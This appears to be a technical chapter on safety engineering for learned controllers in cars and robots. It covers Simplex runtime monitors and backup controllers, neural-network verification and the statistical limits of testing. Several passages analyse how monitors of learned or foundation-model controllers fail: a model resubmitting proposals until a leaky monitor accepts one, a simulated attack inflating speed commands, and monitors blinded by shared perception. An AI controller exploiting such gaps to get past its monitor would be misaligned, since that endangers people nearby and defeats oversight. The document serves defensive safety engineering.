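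A more accurate collision classifier might have prevented this, but the requirement should also protect people when the classifier is wrong. After a minor side impact on a city street, a car that wrongly stays in its lane blocks traffic, but one that wrongly moves with a person underneath may kill them. A better requirement for city streets would therefore be: "After a collision, the car shall remain stationary until a sensor or a person has confirmed that nobody is under or touching it." On a motorway, a stationary car may cause a second crash, so engineers would have to weigh the risks again.

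A power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo robotaxis stopped abruptly before junctions with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of them and forced drivers to swerve around the cars.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. On the day of a large outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation check as a precaution when its service was smaller, and says the check worked in smaller outages. The company eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull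 over and park. The account does not say how many cars got stuck or how long they waited.

Waiting for confirmation can be sensible for one car at one junction, but the power cut made many cars request it from the same staff at once. A test with a single car would not reveal the delays this can cause. Suppose staff can answer 80 requests an hour. In a small outage with 20 requests an hour, cars usually get an answer at once. With 100 an hour, 60 requests are waiting after three hours, and the next car waits 45 minutes.

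Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they can cross more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but the company did not announce a limit on how long a car may wait for an answer. A degradation requirement for such a car should set that limit and state what the car does when it expires. For example, after 30 seconds the car could cross if it can see that the junction is clear, and otherwise park where it does not block emergency vehicles. The operator would have to test this with every car in a district requesting help at once.

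## Handing control to a simpler backup in time

If a car has to park because nobody answers its request for help, and the learned driving model is the part in doubt, the software that parks the car must work without that model. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, has three parts. A high-performance controller, here a learned one, runs the system in normal operation. A backup controller can do less, but engineers have much stronger evidence that it is safe. A runtime monitor tracks the system and selects which of the two controls it.

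Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on critical systems. Simplex suits learned controllers because the safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup, so in principle a team can retrain the model without repeating that argument.

### The switching condition

The monitor must hand control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. This must be true for every state the system could reach before the backup takes effect. If it is false for any of those states, the monitor must switch immediately.

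Suppose a vehicle drives towards an obstacle at 10 m/s and its backup brakes at 5 m/s². The vehicle needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If checking and switching take 0.2 seconds, it travels another 2 metres before braking, so the handover must begin at least 12 metres from the obstacle. Doubling the delay to 0.4 seconds raises that distance to 14 metres. If the monitor starts the handover at 11 metres with the 0.2-second delay, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s.

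The condition covers every reachable state because the learned controller still controls the vehicle during the delay and may give a wrong command. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² for those 0.2 seconds, the vehicle needs 13.3 metres to stop. The monitor has to allow for this distance unless something else limits the acceleration.

A monitor that always hands over at 20 metres would be safe here. But in a warehouse, where something is usually within 20 metres, the backup would drive most of the time and the learned controller would be of little use.

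### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems. The first balances a pole on the end of a rotating arm. A small neural network keeps the pole upright, and a conventional controller is the backup. The researchers estimated the region of states from which the backup can recover as

xᵀPx < 1,

where x holds the angles and speeds of the pole and arm, and P is a matrix that sets the region's shape. The monitor calculates xᵀPx every 2 ms. It hands over when the value reaches 1 and returns control only when the value falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. In a test with a strong push, the network drove the pole towards instability, the backup recovered it and the network then resumed control.

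This monitor checks the pole's current state but does not predict the states it could reach next, so one bad command could carry the pole beyond recovery between checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left out this prediction because time was short and the estimated region is smaller than the true one. They say the problem never occurred in extensive experiments, which is evidence that the margin was large enough but does not prove that the switching condition held.

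The monitor also switches to the backup when the network's command is late. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip to the network took 3.976 ms, only 24 microseconds less than the 4 ms control period.

The second system is a rover that drives along a corridor about two metres wide. Its monitor uses lidar distances to define three zones around the rover. The outer two limit its speed to 1.5 and 1 m/s, and the innermost triggers a stop that a person must acknowledge before the learned controller can resume. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the 100 ms lidar cycle. They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the learned controller's speed commands to 2 m/s. The monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

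The researchers tested the front zones at the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s. They kept the side zones smaller because larger ones would have caused many false stops in the narrow corridor. They justified this partly by assuming that the network never commands more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack broke this assumption. The rover coped at 2 m/s, but a monitor's thresholds should not depend on the controller it checks working correctly.

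### Returning control, and the price of caution

Two controllers that are each stable can make a system unstable if the monitor alternates between them too quickly. Engineers can prevent this with a dwell time, a minimum period that the backup stays in control.

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) calculated when a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path should switch to its backup controller. The backup steers towards a point 1 metre ahead on the path and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s. The researchers ran about 1.2 million simulations to find the states from which the backup returns to the path. The robot strayed at most 0.681 metres in those recoveries. To set the switching threshold, they subtracted 5 centimetres from that distance, because the robot can move that far in one control period. They set the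 dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the length of the longest recovery.

They then compared controllers in simulation on a track with square corners, with 30 runs each.

| Controller | Average speed | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Backup alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| Learned controller with monitor and backup | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |
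| Regulated Pure Pursuit, an existing conventional controller | 0.949 m/s | 0.734 m |

The monitor kept the robot within its 1-metre limit, but the combined system was no faster than the backup alone and strayed farther. The 12.45-second dwell time is a likely reason. The backup covers about 6 metres in that time, and the straight sections were only 7.5 to 10 metres long, so the learned controller had little time before the next corner. The existing controller also stayed within the limit and was almost twice as fast, although nobody had calculated a recoverable region for it. Before adopting Simplex, a team should check that the learned controller still offers an advantage when the monitor intervenes.

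The researchers also tested a deliberately undertrained controller. It strayed 2.753 metres from the path on its own and 0.936 metres with the monitor and backup. The second figure was within the limit but well above the 0.681 metres that the simulations had predicted, because the sharp corners created situations that the simulated paths did not include. Had the limit been 0.9 metres, the robot would have exceeded it even though the analysis had predicted that it would not.

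### Predicting during operation

Reachability analysis calculates which states a system could reach, given uncertainty about its current state, commands and surroundings. Real-time reachability does this during operation. At each step, the monitor starts with a set of states that contains the true one, calculates where the system could go next, and checks that the backup could recover from every state it could reach. Because the check covers only the current situation, the monitor can leave the learned controller in charge for longer than a threshold fixed in advance for the worst case would allow.

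Computing time limits how accurately the monitor can predict which states the system could reach. The true set of reachable states usually has a curved shape, so the program encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box. The box includes some states that the system cannot reach, and each further prediction step adds more, so the monitor hands over control too early. Tighter shapes take longer to calculate, and engineers struggle to guarantee that the calculation will always finish within the control period.

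In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) move most of this work to the design stage. For each backup, they calculate separate recoverable regions for different path curvatures, which takes a laptop about 100 minutes. During operation, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead, predicts the robot's next state and checks whether that state lies in the stored regions for that curvature. They also replace the fixed dwell time with a condition on the state, so the learned controller resumes as soon as the robot is close enough to its path.

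### Choosing among several backups

This newer system has two backups. One has a target speed of 1 m/s and can recover the robot from more states than the other, which has a target speed of 1.5 m/s. The monitor leaves the learned controller in charge as long as at least one backup could recover the robot. During a recovery, the monitor can switch to the other backup if that one will finish sooner.

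To test this, the researchers reversed the steering commands for three seconds in each of 1,000 simulated runs per set-up. With both backups available, the monitor handed over control at an average deviation of 0.439 metres, compared with 0.406 for the slower backup alone and 0.392 for the faster one alone. The robot always stayed within 1 metre of its path. Having both backups therefore gave the main controller modestly more freedom, by around a tenth.

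Predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in these simulations because they used the same equations of motion as the analysis, but it was not enough on the real robot.

| Prediction | Largest deviation, one backup | Largest deviation, both backups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

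The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond, so the robot could reach more states before the backup took effect than the monitor assumed. At 0.5 seconds, each backup was safe alone, but with both available the robot broke the 1-metre limit three times, when the monitor switched directly to the faster one. Each added backup therefore needs tests of switching to and from it.

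Finally, the robot drove an outdoor route controlled by a neural network that had learned from a human driver. The researchers set the system to predict 0.6 seconds ahead, between a value that had failed and one that had worked. In three runs, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and each run needed about one brief intervention. These runs show that the system works in practice, but three are too few to show much about how often it might fail.

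### Foundation models as the learned controller

Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those that process language and images. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them as the learned controller in a Simplex system. The model generates actions, but the monitor controls whether they are carried out. The monitor can reject or modify a single action to address a local problem, and it hands control to the backup if the assumptions behind the model's operation no longer hold.

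The paper, a research agenda that reports no experiment, identifies two limits. Some safety properties depend on future events or take too long to check during operation. Thresholds that engineers set by testing are evidence of where a system tends to fail, not guarantees.

Slow models create a further problem because a plan that was safe when the monitor approved it may become unsafe before the next one arrives. Some of the driving models that Huang and colleagues timed need more than a second per plan, and a vehicle at 10 m/s travels over 10 metres in that time. The monitor therefore has to keep checking each plan while the vehicle carries it out.

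A foundation model can also produce many proposals until the monitor accepts one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate what this does to a monitor that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals. If its errors are independent and all the proposals are unsafe, the probability that it accepts at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

after k attempts, which is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. The model does not have to be trying to deceive the monitor. Repetition is enough.

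Their remedy is for the monitor to work out the whole set of safe actions before it considers any proposal, and to limit the probability that this set contains an unsafe one. The probability of accepting an unsafe action then stays within that limit, however many proposals the model makes. The limits for individual decisions add up over time, so a monitor that decides 20 times a second must keep each one to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to meet a total of 10⁻⁵ per hour. An error rate of 5% per decision is far too high to meet that total.

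### Requirements on the monitor

A monitor misses a dangerous situation if it raises no alarm or raises one too late for the backup to succeed. The risk budget determines how often this may happen. Suppose the learned controller heads for a collision once in 100 hours and the vehicle may collide at most once in a million hours. The monitor and backup together may then fail in at most one of 10,000 such situations. If each gets half of this allowance, the monitor may miss at most one in 20,000. To confirm that rate by testing alone, at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 60,000 independent dangerous situations without a miss. This is a strong reason to keep the monitor simple enough to analyse mathematically.

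False alarms need a limit too. If a monitor checks 20 times a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks, it interrupts the learned controller every 50 seconds on average. With a dwell time of 12.45 seconds, the backup would be in control for a fifth of the time. To limit false handovers to one in ten hours, the false alarm rate must be no more than about 1.4 per million checks.

The two limits conflict. The 2026 delivery robot estimates a path's curvature by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints. It can underestimate a sharp bend and miss a danger if it uses many waypoints, but noise in the data causes false alarms if it uses few. The researchers chose the larger number for the real robot to avoid false alarms, so they would have to examine the risk of missed bends more closely.

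The time allowed for the monitor to decide counts toward the switching delay. In 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the monitor took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, within a control period of 50 ms. The worst case was almost 150 times the average, and Jäger and colleagues say that the worst case needs a formal timing analysis. Engineers must also specify what happens if the monitor stops working. One solution is for the backup to take over unless the monitor renews the learned controller's permission every 50 ms.

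Finally, the monitor and backup must not fail together with the learned controller. Nesti and colleagues ran the two sides in isolated parts of one computer, which stops faulty or compromised software from spreading but does not protect against a fault in their shared power supply. A second copy of the same program would not help either, because it would have the same software faults. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to a hierarchy of software agents, cites experience from nuclear plants, where such faults are the main concern about components failing together. The established defence is to use different designs.

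### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether the model's input resembles its training data. It scores how unusual each image is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Nesti and colleagues suggested this check as an additional trigger but did not test it.

These detectors must meet the same four requirements, and false alarms are a particular problem because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar in a way that matters, and a detector flags 95% of these images but also 1% of ordinary ones. Then only about one alarm in 100 is genuine. Requiring several alarms in a row would filter out isolated errors but use up some of the time available for the handover.

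A model can also be wrong about familiar images. It may recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume and still miss one in an ordinary coat. The missed-alarm rate should therefore count the dangerous errors that the detector fails to flag, not only the unusual images.

### When the backup relies on the same perception

The switching condition concerns the true state of the system, but the monitor has only an estimate of it. If a learned detector misses a pedestrian and the monitor relies on that detector, the monitor does not switch. Even if it did, a backup with the same information would not brake for the pedestrian. The guarantee then holds only for the estimated road, which has no pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about symbolic world models, which list the objects around a vehicle and how they relate. Reasoning about such a model can be formally correct even when the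 model is wrong.

Wan and colleagues prove that no cleverer monitor can escape this problem. They consider two situations that require different decisions, such as an empty road and a road with a pedestrian hidden in fog. Their result is

α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where α limits the probability that the monitor permits an unsafe action and β is the probability that it fails to permit a safe one when it should. The term δ measures how well the sensor readings distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the fog hides the pedestrian completely, δ is 0. A monitor that lets the car proceed on an empty road 99% of the time (β = 0.01) must then accept a value of at least 0.99 for α. To bring α down to 0.0001 with the same β, the readings must differ enough to raise δ to about 0.99. Engineers can achieve this only with better information or by restricting where the car may drive.

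One way to get better information is to give the backup its own sensor and a conventional detection method. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, took this approach to collision avoidance. As Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe it, the safety layer uses lidar and a classical algorithm that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

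y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The guarantee then covers a 60-centimetre obstacle up to 40 metres away, but a 30-centimetre one only up to 10 metres. With the braking and delay from the opening example, the vehicle may drive at 19 m/s if it only has to stop for the taller obstacle, and at 9 m/s if it must also stop for the shorter one. The requirement must therefore state the smallest obstacle that the backup has to detect.

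This protection requires an extra sensor, and it can also slow the car down considerably even when the learned software is working correctly. The safety layer detects that something is there but not what it is, and its only response is a full stop.

*Synergistic Simplex* aims to recover some of the lost performance by having the safety layer request a new plan before it overrides the learned software. The request lists the limits that the first plan would break. The safety proof assumes that the safety layer never approves an unsafe action. With a 5% error rate, a second attempt would raise the risk to almost 10%, by Wan and colleagues' calculation. The request also adds to the switching delay, so at 10 m/s a 0.1-second request adds a metre to the handover distance.

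The design also lets the safety layer use the learned lane detector, although safety standards normally prohibit this. The researchers treat lane detection as independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output. Two functions that read the same camera can meet this definition, even though dirt on the lens could cause errors in both.

An independent backup is also of no use if it is switched off, as Volvo's emergency braking was in the Tempe crash.

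The rover's monitor is only partly independent of the neural network. It uses lidar and not the camera, but the network steers by the same three lidar distances. If the lidar fails to register a glass door, neither the network nor the monitor will react to it.

Engineers can also allow for errors in the estimate by assuming the worst state within stated bounds. If the vehicle in the opening example may be half a metre closer to the obstacle and half a metre per second faster than the monitor calculates, the handover must begin at 13.6 metres instead of 12. Wider bounds make the system more cautious, and bounds based on clear weather may be too narrow in fog. Bounds do not help if an obstacle is missing from the estimate, because the monitor then has no distance to apply them to.

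## Checking behaviour before release by proof and by testing

A backup controller and its monitor protect people only if they behave as specified. Before release, engineers have to show that they do, and that any claims made about the learned model are true. A proof covers every input in a stated set, but it needs a requirement in mathematical form. Testing does not need this, but it covers only the inputs tried and cannot demonstrate very low failure rates in a reasonable time.

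### From a requirement to a property

To prove something about a neural network, engineers write the requirement as a property of the function that the network computes. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, define the task as showing that

N(X) ⊆ ψ,

where N is the network, X a set of inputs and ψ the set of permitted outputs. In words, every input in X must produce an output in ψ. X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so no test can try them all.

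A small invented example shows how a proof works. A steering network receives a car's distance from the lane centre, a, and its heading error, b, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It has two neurons,

h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a − b),

and its steering command in degrees is y = h₁ + h₂. Engineers call the function max(0, z) a ReLU, and it is the most common building block in the networks that they verify. The requirement is that y never exceeds a stated limit.

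The method that needs the least computation calculates a lower and an upper bound for each neuron separately. Since a + b lies between −2 and 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same holds for h₂, so the method bounds y between 0 and 4. But y never reaches 4, because a change in b that raises a + b lowers a − b by the same amount, which the separate bounds don't take into account.

Methods such as DeepPoly keep it by bounding each neuron with a formula and not just with two numbers. For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 2)/2. Therefore

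y ≤ (a + b + 2)/2 + (a − b + 2)/2 = a + 2 ≤ 3.

The b cancels out, which lowers the bound from 4 to 3. It is still too high, because the straight line lies above the ReLU everywhere except at its two ends.

An exact search removes the remaining error by treating each neuron as either on or off. If both are on, y = 2a. If only one is on, y is a + b or a − b, and if both are off, y is 0. None of these can exceed 2, and y equals 2 when a = 1 and b = 0.

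| Limit on y | Intervals (y ≤ 4) | Straight-line bounds (y ≤ 3) | Exact search (y ≤ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Unknown | Verified | Verified |
| 2.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Verified |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Violated at a = 1, b = 0 |

"Verified" means that the property holds for every input in X. "Violated" means that the search found an input that breaks it, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. "Unknown" means that the bounds were too loose or time ran out. An "unknown" result is not evidence of a fault, since the network does respect the limit of 2.5, but it is not evidence of safety either.

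The number of cases doubles with each neuron, so two neurons give four cases and 300 give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical tools therefore calculate bounds first and split a problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose to decide it. This procedure is called branch and bound.

### Proofs about ACAS Xu

The best-known test of these methods involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that advises when and how sharply to turn. An early design took its advice from a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated an exact verification method on these networks.

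Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the networks have since become a standard benchmark. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property holds in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

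Proving that a network satisfies a property may do little to show that it prevents collisions. One of the ten properties requires that the network not give "clear of conflict" the best score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. But the property assumes speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder, so if they were at the same height they would meet in less than a second. A turn of 3 degrees a second would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Checking this property can therefore expose a faulty network, but a network that passes may still give its warning far too late.

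Avoiding a collision depends on the closed loop, in which each piece of advice changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. If a network alternates between "turn left" and "turn right", it never outputs "clear", but the aircraft still flies almost straight ahead. To prove safety, engineers have to combine the network with the aircraft's equations of motion and track all possible states through many decisions.

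In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran checked whether the networks' successive decisions would keep two aircraft apart. They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice immediately and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Their result applies only to the early networks, but it shows that years of work on verifying single decisions had not settled whether those decisions would prevent collisions.

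Closed-loop proofs are possible for small systems. The 2026 competition included 12 networks that combined a controller, the equations of motion and a learned certificate, which marks the states from which the system can stay safe. The systems had two to six state variables, and the tools had to check each certificate over the full range of states. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates correct and six wrong. Two tools also solved all 80 problems about the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone. Those problems replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

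### What verification tools can do in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which a team led from the University of Illinois develops, won both times. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Its results varied greatly between benchmarks:

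| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Verified | Violated | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Object recognition under camera movement | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
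| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The National Academies committee wrote in 2025 that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks and cover only very restricted kinds of change to an image. Two results on VGG-16 now qualify the claim about scale. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the network, with time limits averaging 20 minutes per property. Singh and colleagues completed a DeepPoly analysis of a version with 13.6 million neurons, whereas no earlier DeepPoly program in their comparison had completed a network with even a million. Completing the analysis does not guarantee that its bounds are tight enough to prove anything.

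The second half of the committee's judgement is still correct. Each VGG-16 property concerns changes to the pixels of a single photograph, so proving 18 of them does not show how the network would behave on the more than 100,000 images that a car's camera can take in an hour.

High accuracy does not make a network easier to verify. Two of the three traffic-sign networks classified more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but no tool could prove any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

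Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, the dataset of very small pictures. The network with the best proven result classified 83.5% of unaltered test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the test pictures, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 on a scale of 255. It ran out of time on another 6.6%, so the true share is between 66.0% and 72.6%. When the permitted change was 8, the best network classified only 57.7% of unaltered pictures correctly.

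### Trusting the verification tool

Verification tools sometimes give wrong answers. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave only one. The tool with the most gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

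A wrong "violated" result is easy to detect by running the network on the supposed counterexample, but a wrong "verified" result is detected only if someone else finds a real counterexample. In the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, whereas α,β-CROWN proved only 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the researchers who built the benchmark had removed most of the problems that had counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so its result could be a real advance or an undetected error.

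The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a safety team could ask for agreement between two tools that work differently. The way a tool was written is a poor guide to its reliability. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the code for Vibecheck over two months, and the tool came second with no recorded errors.

Rounding is another source of error. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and different chips can round differently. A property proved with a tiny margin may therefore fail in the car. The competition's organisers could not remove this problem, but they made the outcome repeatable by specifying the software that checks counterexamples. Delseny and colleagues list floating-point effects among the implementation issues that their white paper on certification does not cover. Engineers can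 allow for rounding errors by proving a slightly stricter limit than required. They should also verify the final version of the network, because compressing it to fit the car's computer changes the function it computes.

### Why perception requirements resist proof

Zheng and colleagues stress that a proof about a network gives practical assurance only if somebody connects it to a system requirement. To do this for the requirement "the component detects every pedestrian within 50 metres", engineers would have to define the set of all images that show such a pedestrian, which, as Salay and Czarnecki argued, nobody can do.

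Most image benchmarks therefore use a substitute called local robustness. The engineer picks one correctly labelled image and checks whether any small change to its pixels can change the label. This is useful against deliberate tampering and shows how stable the network is. However, a model that always gives the same answer would pass, as it would with the human-referenced requirements.

The changes that proofs can cover are also tiny compared with those on a road. The camera-movement benchmark in the table is more realistic than most because it calculates how an image changes when an indoor robot's camera moves or turns. But the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A car at 30 mph travels a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second.

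Some researchers have tried to replace the missing definition with a second network that generates images. In one benchmark, this generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a matching camera image. Another network then estimates the distance from that image, and the verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. This property is much closer to a safety requirement. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved it in eight of the 21 problems, found violations in 12 and left one unsolved. However, a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so if the generator never produces an overturned lorry, the proof does not apply to one. Engineers can find out how well the generated images match real roads only by testing.

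Proof works much better when the inputs have a physical meaning. In the benchmark on aircraft parts, the networks estimate a part's remaining life from sensor readings. Some properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when certain readings change, and others require it to stay in an expected range. Seven tools solved all 62 problems. The properties resemble the partial specifications that Salay and Czarnecki recommended in 2018.

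### What failure-free hours can show

For most perception requirements, engineers have to rely on tests. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers need a failure-free run so long that a system with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

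e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = 3.0/λ.

For a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the figure in the lane-centring study, T is 3 × 10⁸ hours, or about 34,000 years.

| Permitted failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One vehicle running non-stop | 1,000 vehicles running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

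A single failure during the test raises the last requirement to about 54,000 vehicle-years. The calculation also assumes that test conditions match real use and that the system stays the same. A new version of the model is a different system, so testing would strictly have to start again from zero.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods could not demonstrate that conventional software meets the failure rates aviation requires.

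In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if an observer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of another s failure-free hours is t/(t + s). When s = t, this is one half. A million failure-free hours therefore justify only 50% confidence that the next million will also be failure-free, far short of an expected 100 million hours between failures.

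Kalra and Paddock applied the calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 mph. Estimating their fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

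A commercial fleet of 2,500 cars running non-stop at 25 mph would cover 275 million miles in six months. But those cars would already be carrying passengers among other road users, so the evidence would come too late to support the decision to release them. A failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, which at 25 mph is one failure in 2.5 billion miles, is also stricter than the human benchmark.

The number of tests matters less if they all share a flaw. The National Academies committee describes a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow behind the bears. Test pictures from the same source would contain the same snow, so a larger test set would only make the misleading score more precise. The committee recommends changing backgrounds and other irrelevant details to see whether the answers change. A few hundred pictures altered this way can expose a fault that millions of ordinary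 ones would miss.

### Ways to shorten the test

Engineers can collect more hours in simulation. A company that runs 100,000 copies of a driving simulator at normal speed accumulates 300 million hours in about four months. This supports the claim of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour only if the system fails on the road no more often than it does in the simulator. Suppose low sun on a wet road blinds the camera once in a million hours, and the simulator does not reproduce this glare. The simulated cars may complete all 300 million hours without a failure, even though the real failure rate is 100 times the limit. Engineers would need about three million failure-free hours on real roads to rule out an omission of this size by observation, and the full 300 million to rule out every omission that could push the failure rate above the limit.

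Failures in simulation are more informative than successes, because engineers can recreate a simulated crash on a test track to see whether it also happens there. They can also check the simulator against measurements from common situations, such as braking distances or the distance at which the detector first recognises a pedestrian. Close agreement makes the simulator more credible for common situations but does not show how well it represents rare ones.

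Importance sampling saves time by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If situation s has probability p(s) on the road and q(s) in the simulation, each simulated failure in s counts as p(s)/q(s) failures. In the simplest case, engineers simulate only one dangerous situation. Suppose this is a very close cut-in, which happens once in 100,000 hours. If the car fails in at most one of 1,000 such cut-ins, these failures occur at a rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per hour. About 3,000 simulated cut-ins without a failure are enough to support this limit at 95% confidence.

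This saving depends on knowing p(s) and on sampling every situation in which the car can fail. Engineers can estimate how often cut-ins happen from a million hours of ordinary traffic recordings, which would contain about ten of them. They cannot do this for a situation they have not thought of. If the car always fails when it meets an overturned lorry, and this happens once in ten million hours, that situation alone produces ten times the permitted rate, and simulating more cut-ins will not reveal it.

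Assessors can also use evidence from outside the test, such as proofs or the record of similar systems. With Bayesian statistics, they express this evidence as a prior belief about the failure rate, then update it with the test results. Because the choice of prior can decide the outcome, some researchers use conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the belief they can defend, and the calculation assumes the least favourable prior consistent with it.

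Suppose they are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, ten times better than required. In the worst case, that 90% sits exactly at 10⁻⁹ and the remaining 10% just above the limit of 10⁻⁸. After T hours without a failure, the probability that the system meets the limit is

0.9e^(−T/10⁹) / (0.9e^(−T/10⁹) + 0.1e^(−T/10⁸)).

If assessors start with 90% confidence that a system's failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, a million failure-free hours raise that confidence to 90.08%. Reaching 95% would take 83 million hours, or about 9,500 years. This is less than a third of the original 34,000 years, but the claim still rests almost entirely on what the assessors believed before the test. A strong prior may be reasonable for conventional software that engineers have proved correct, but it is hard to say what would justify 90% confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁹ for a learned pedestrian detector.

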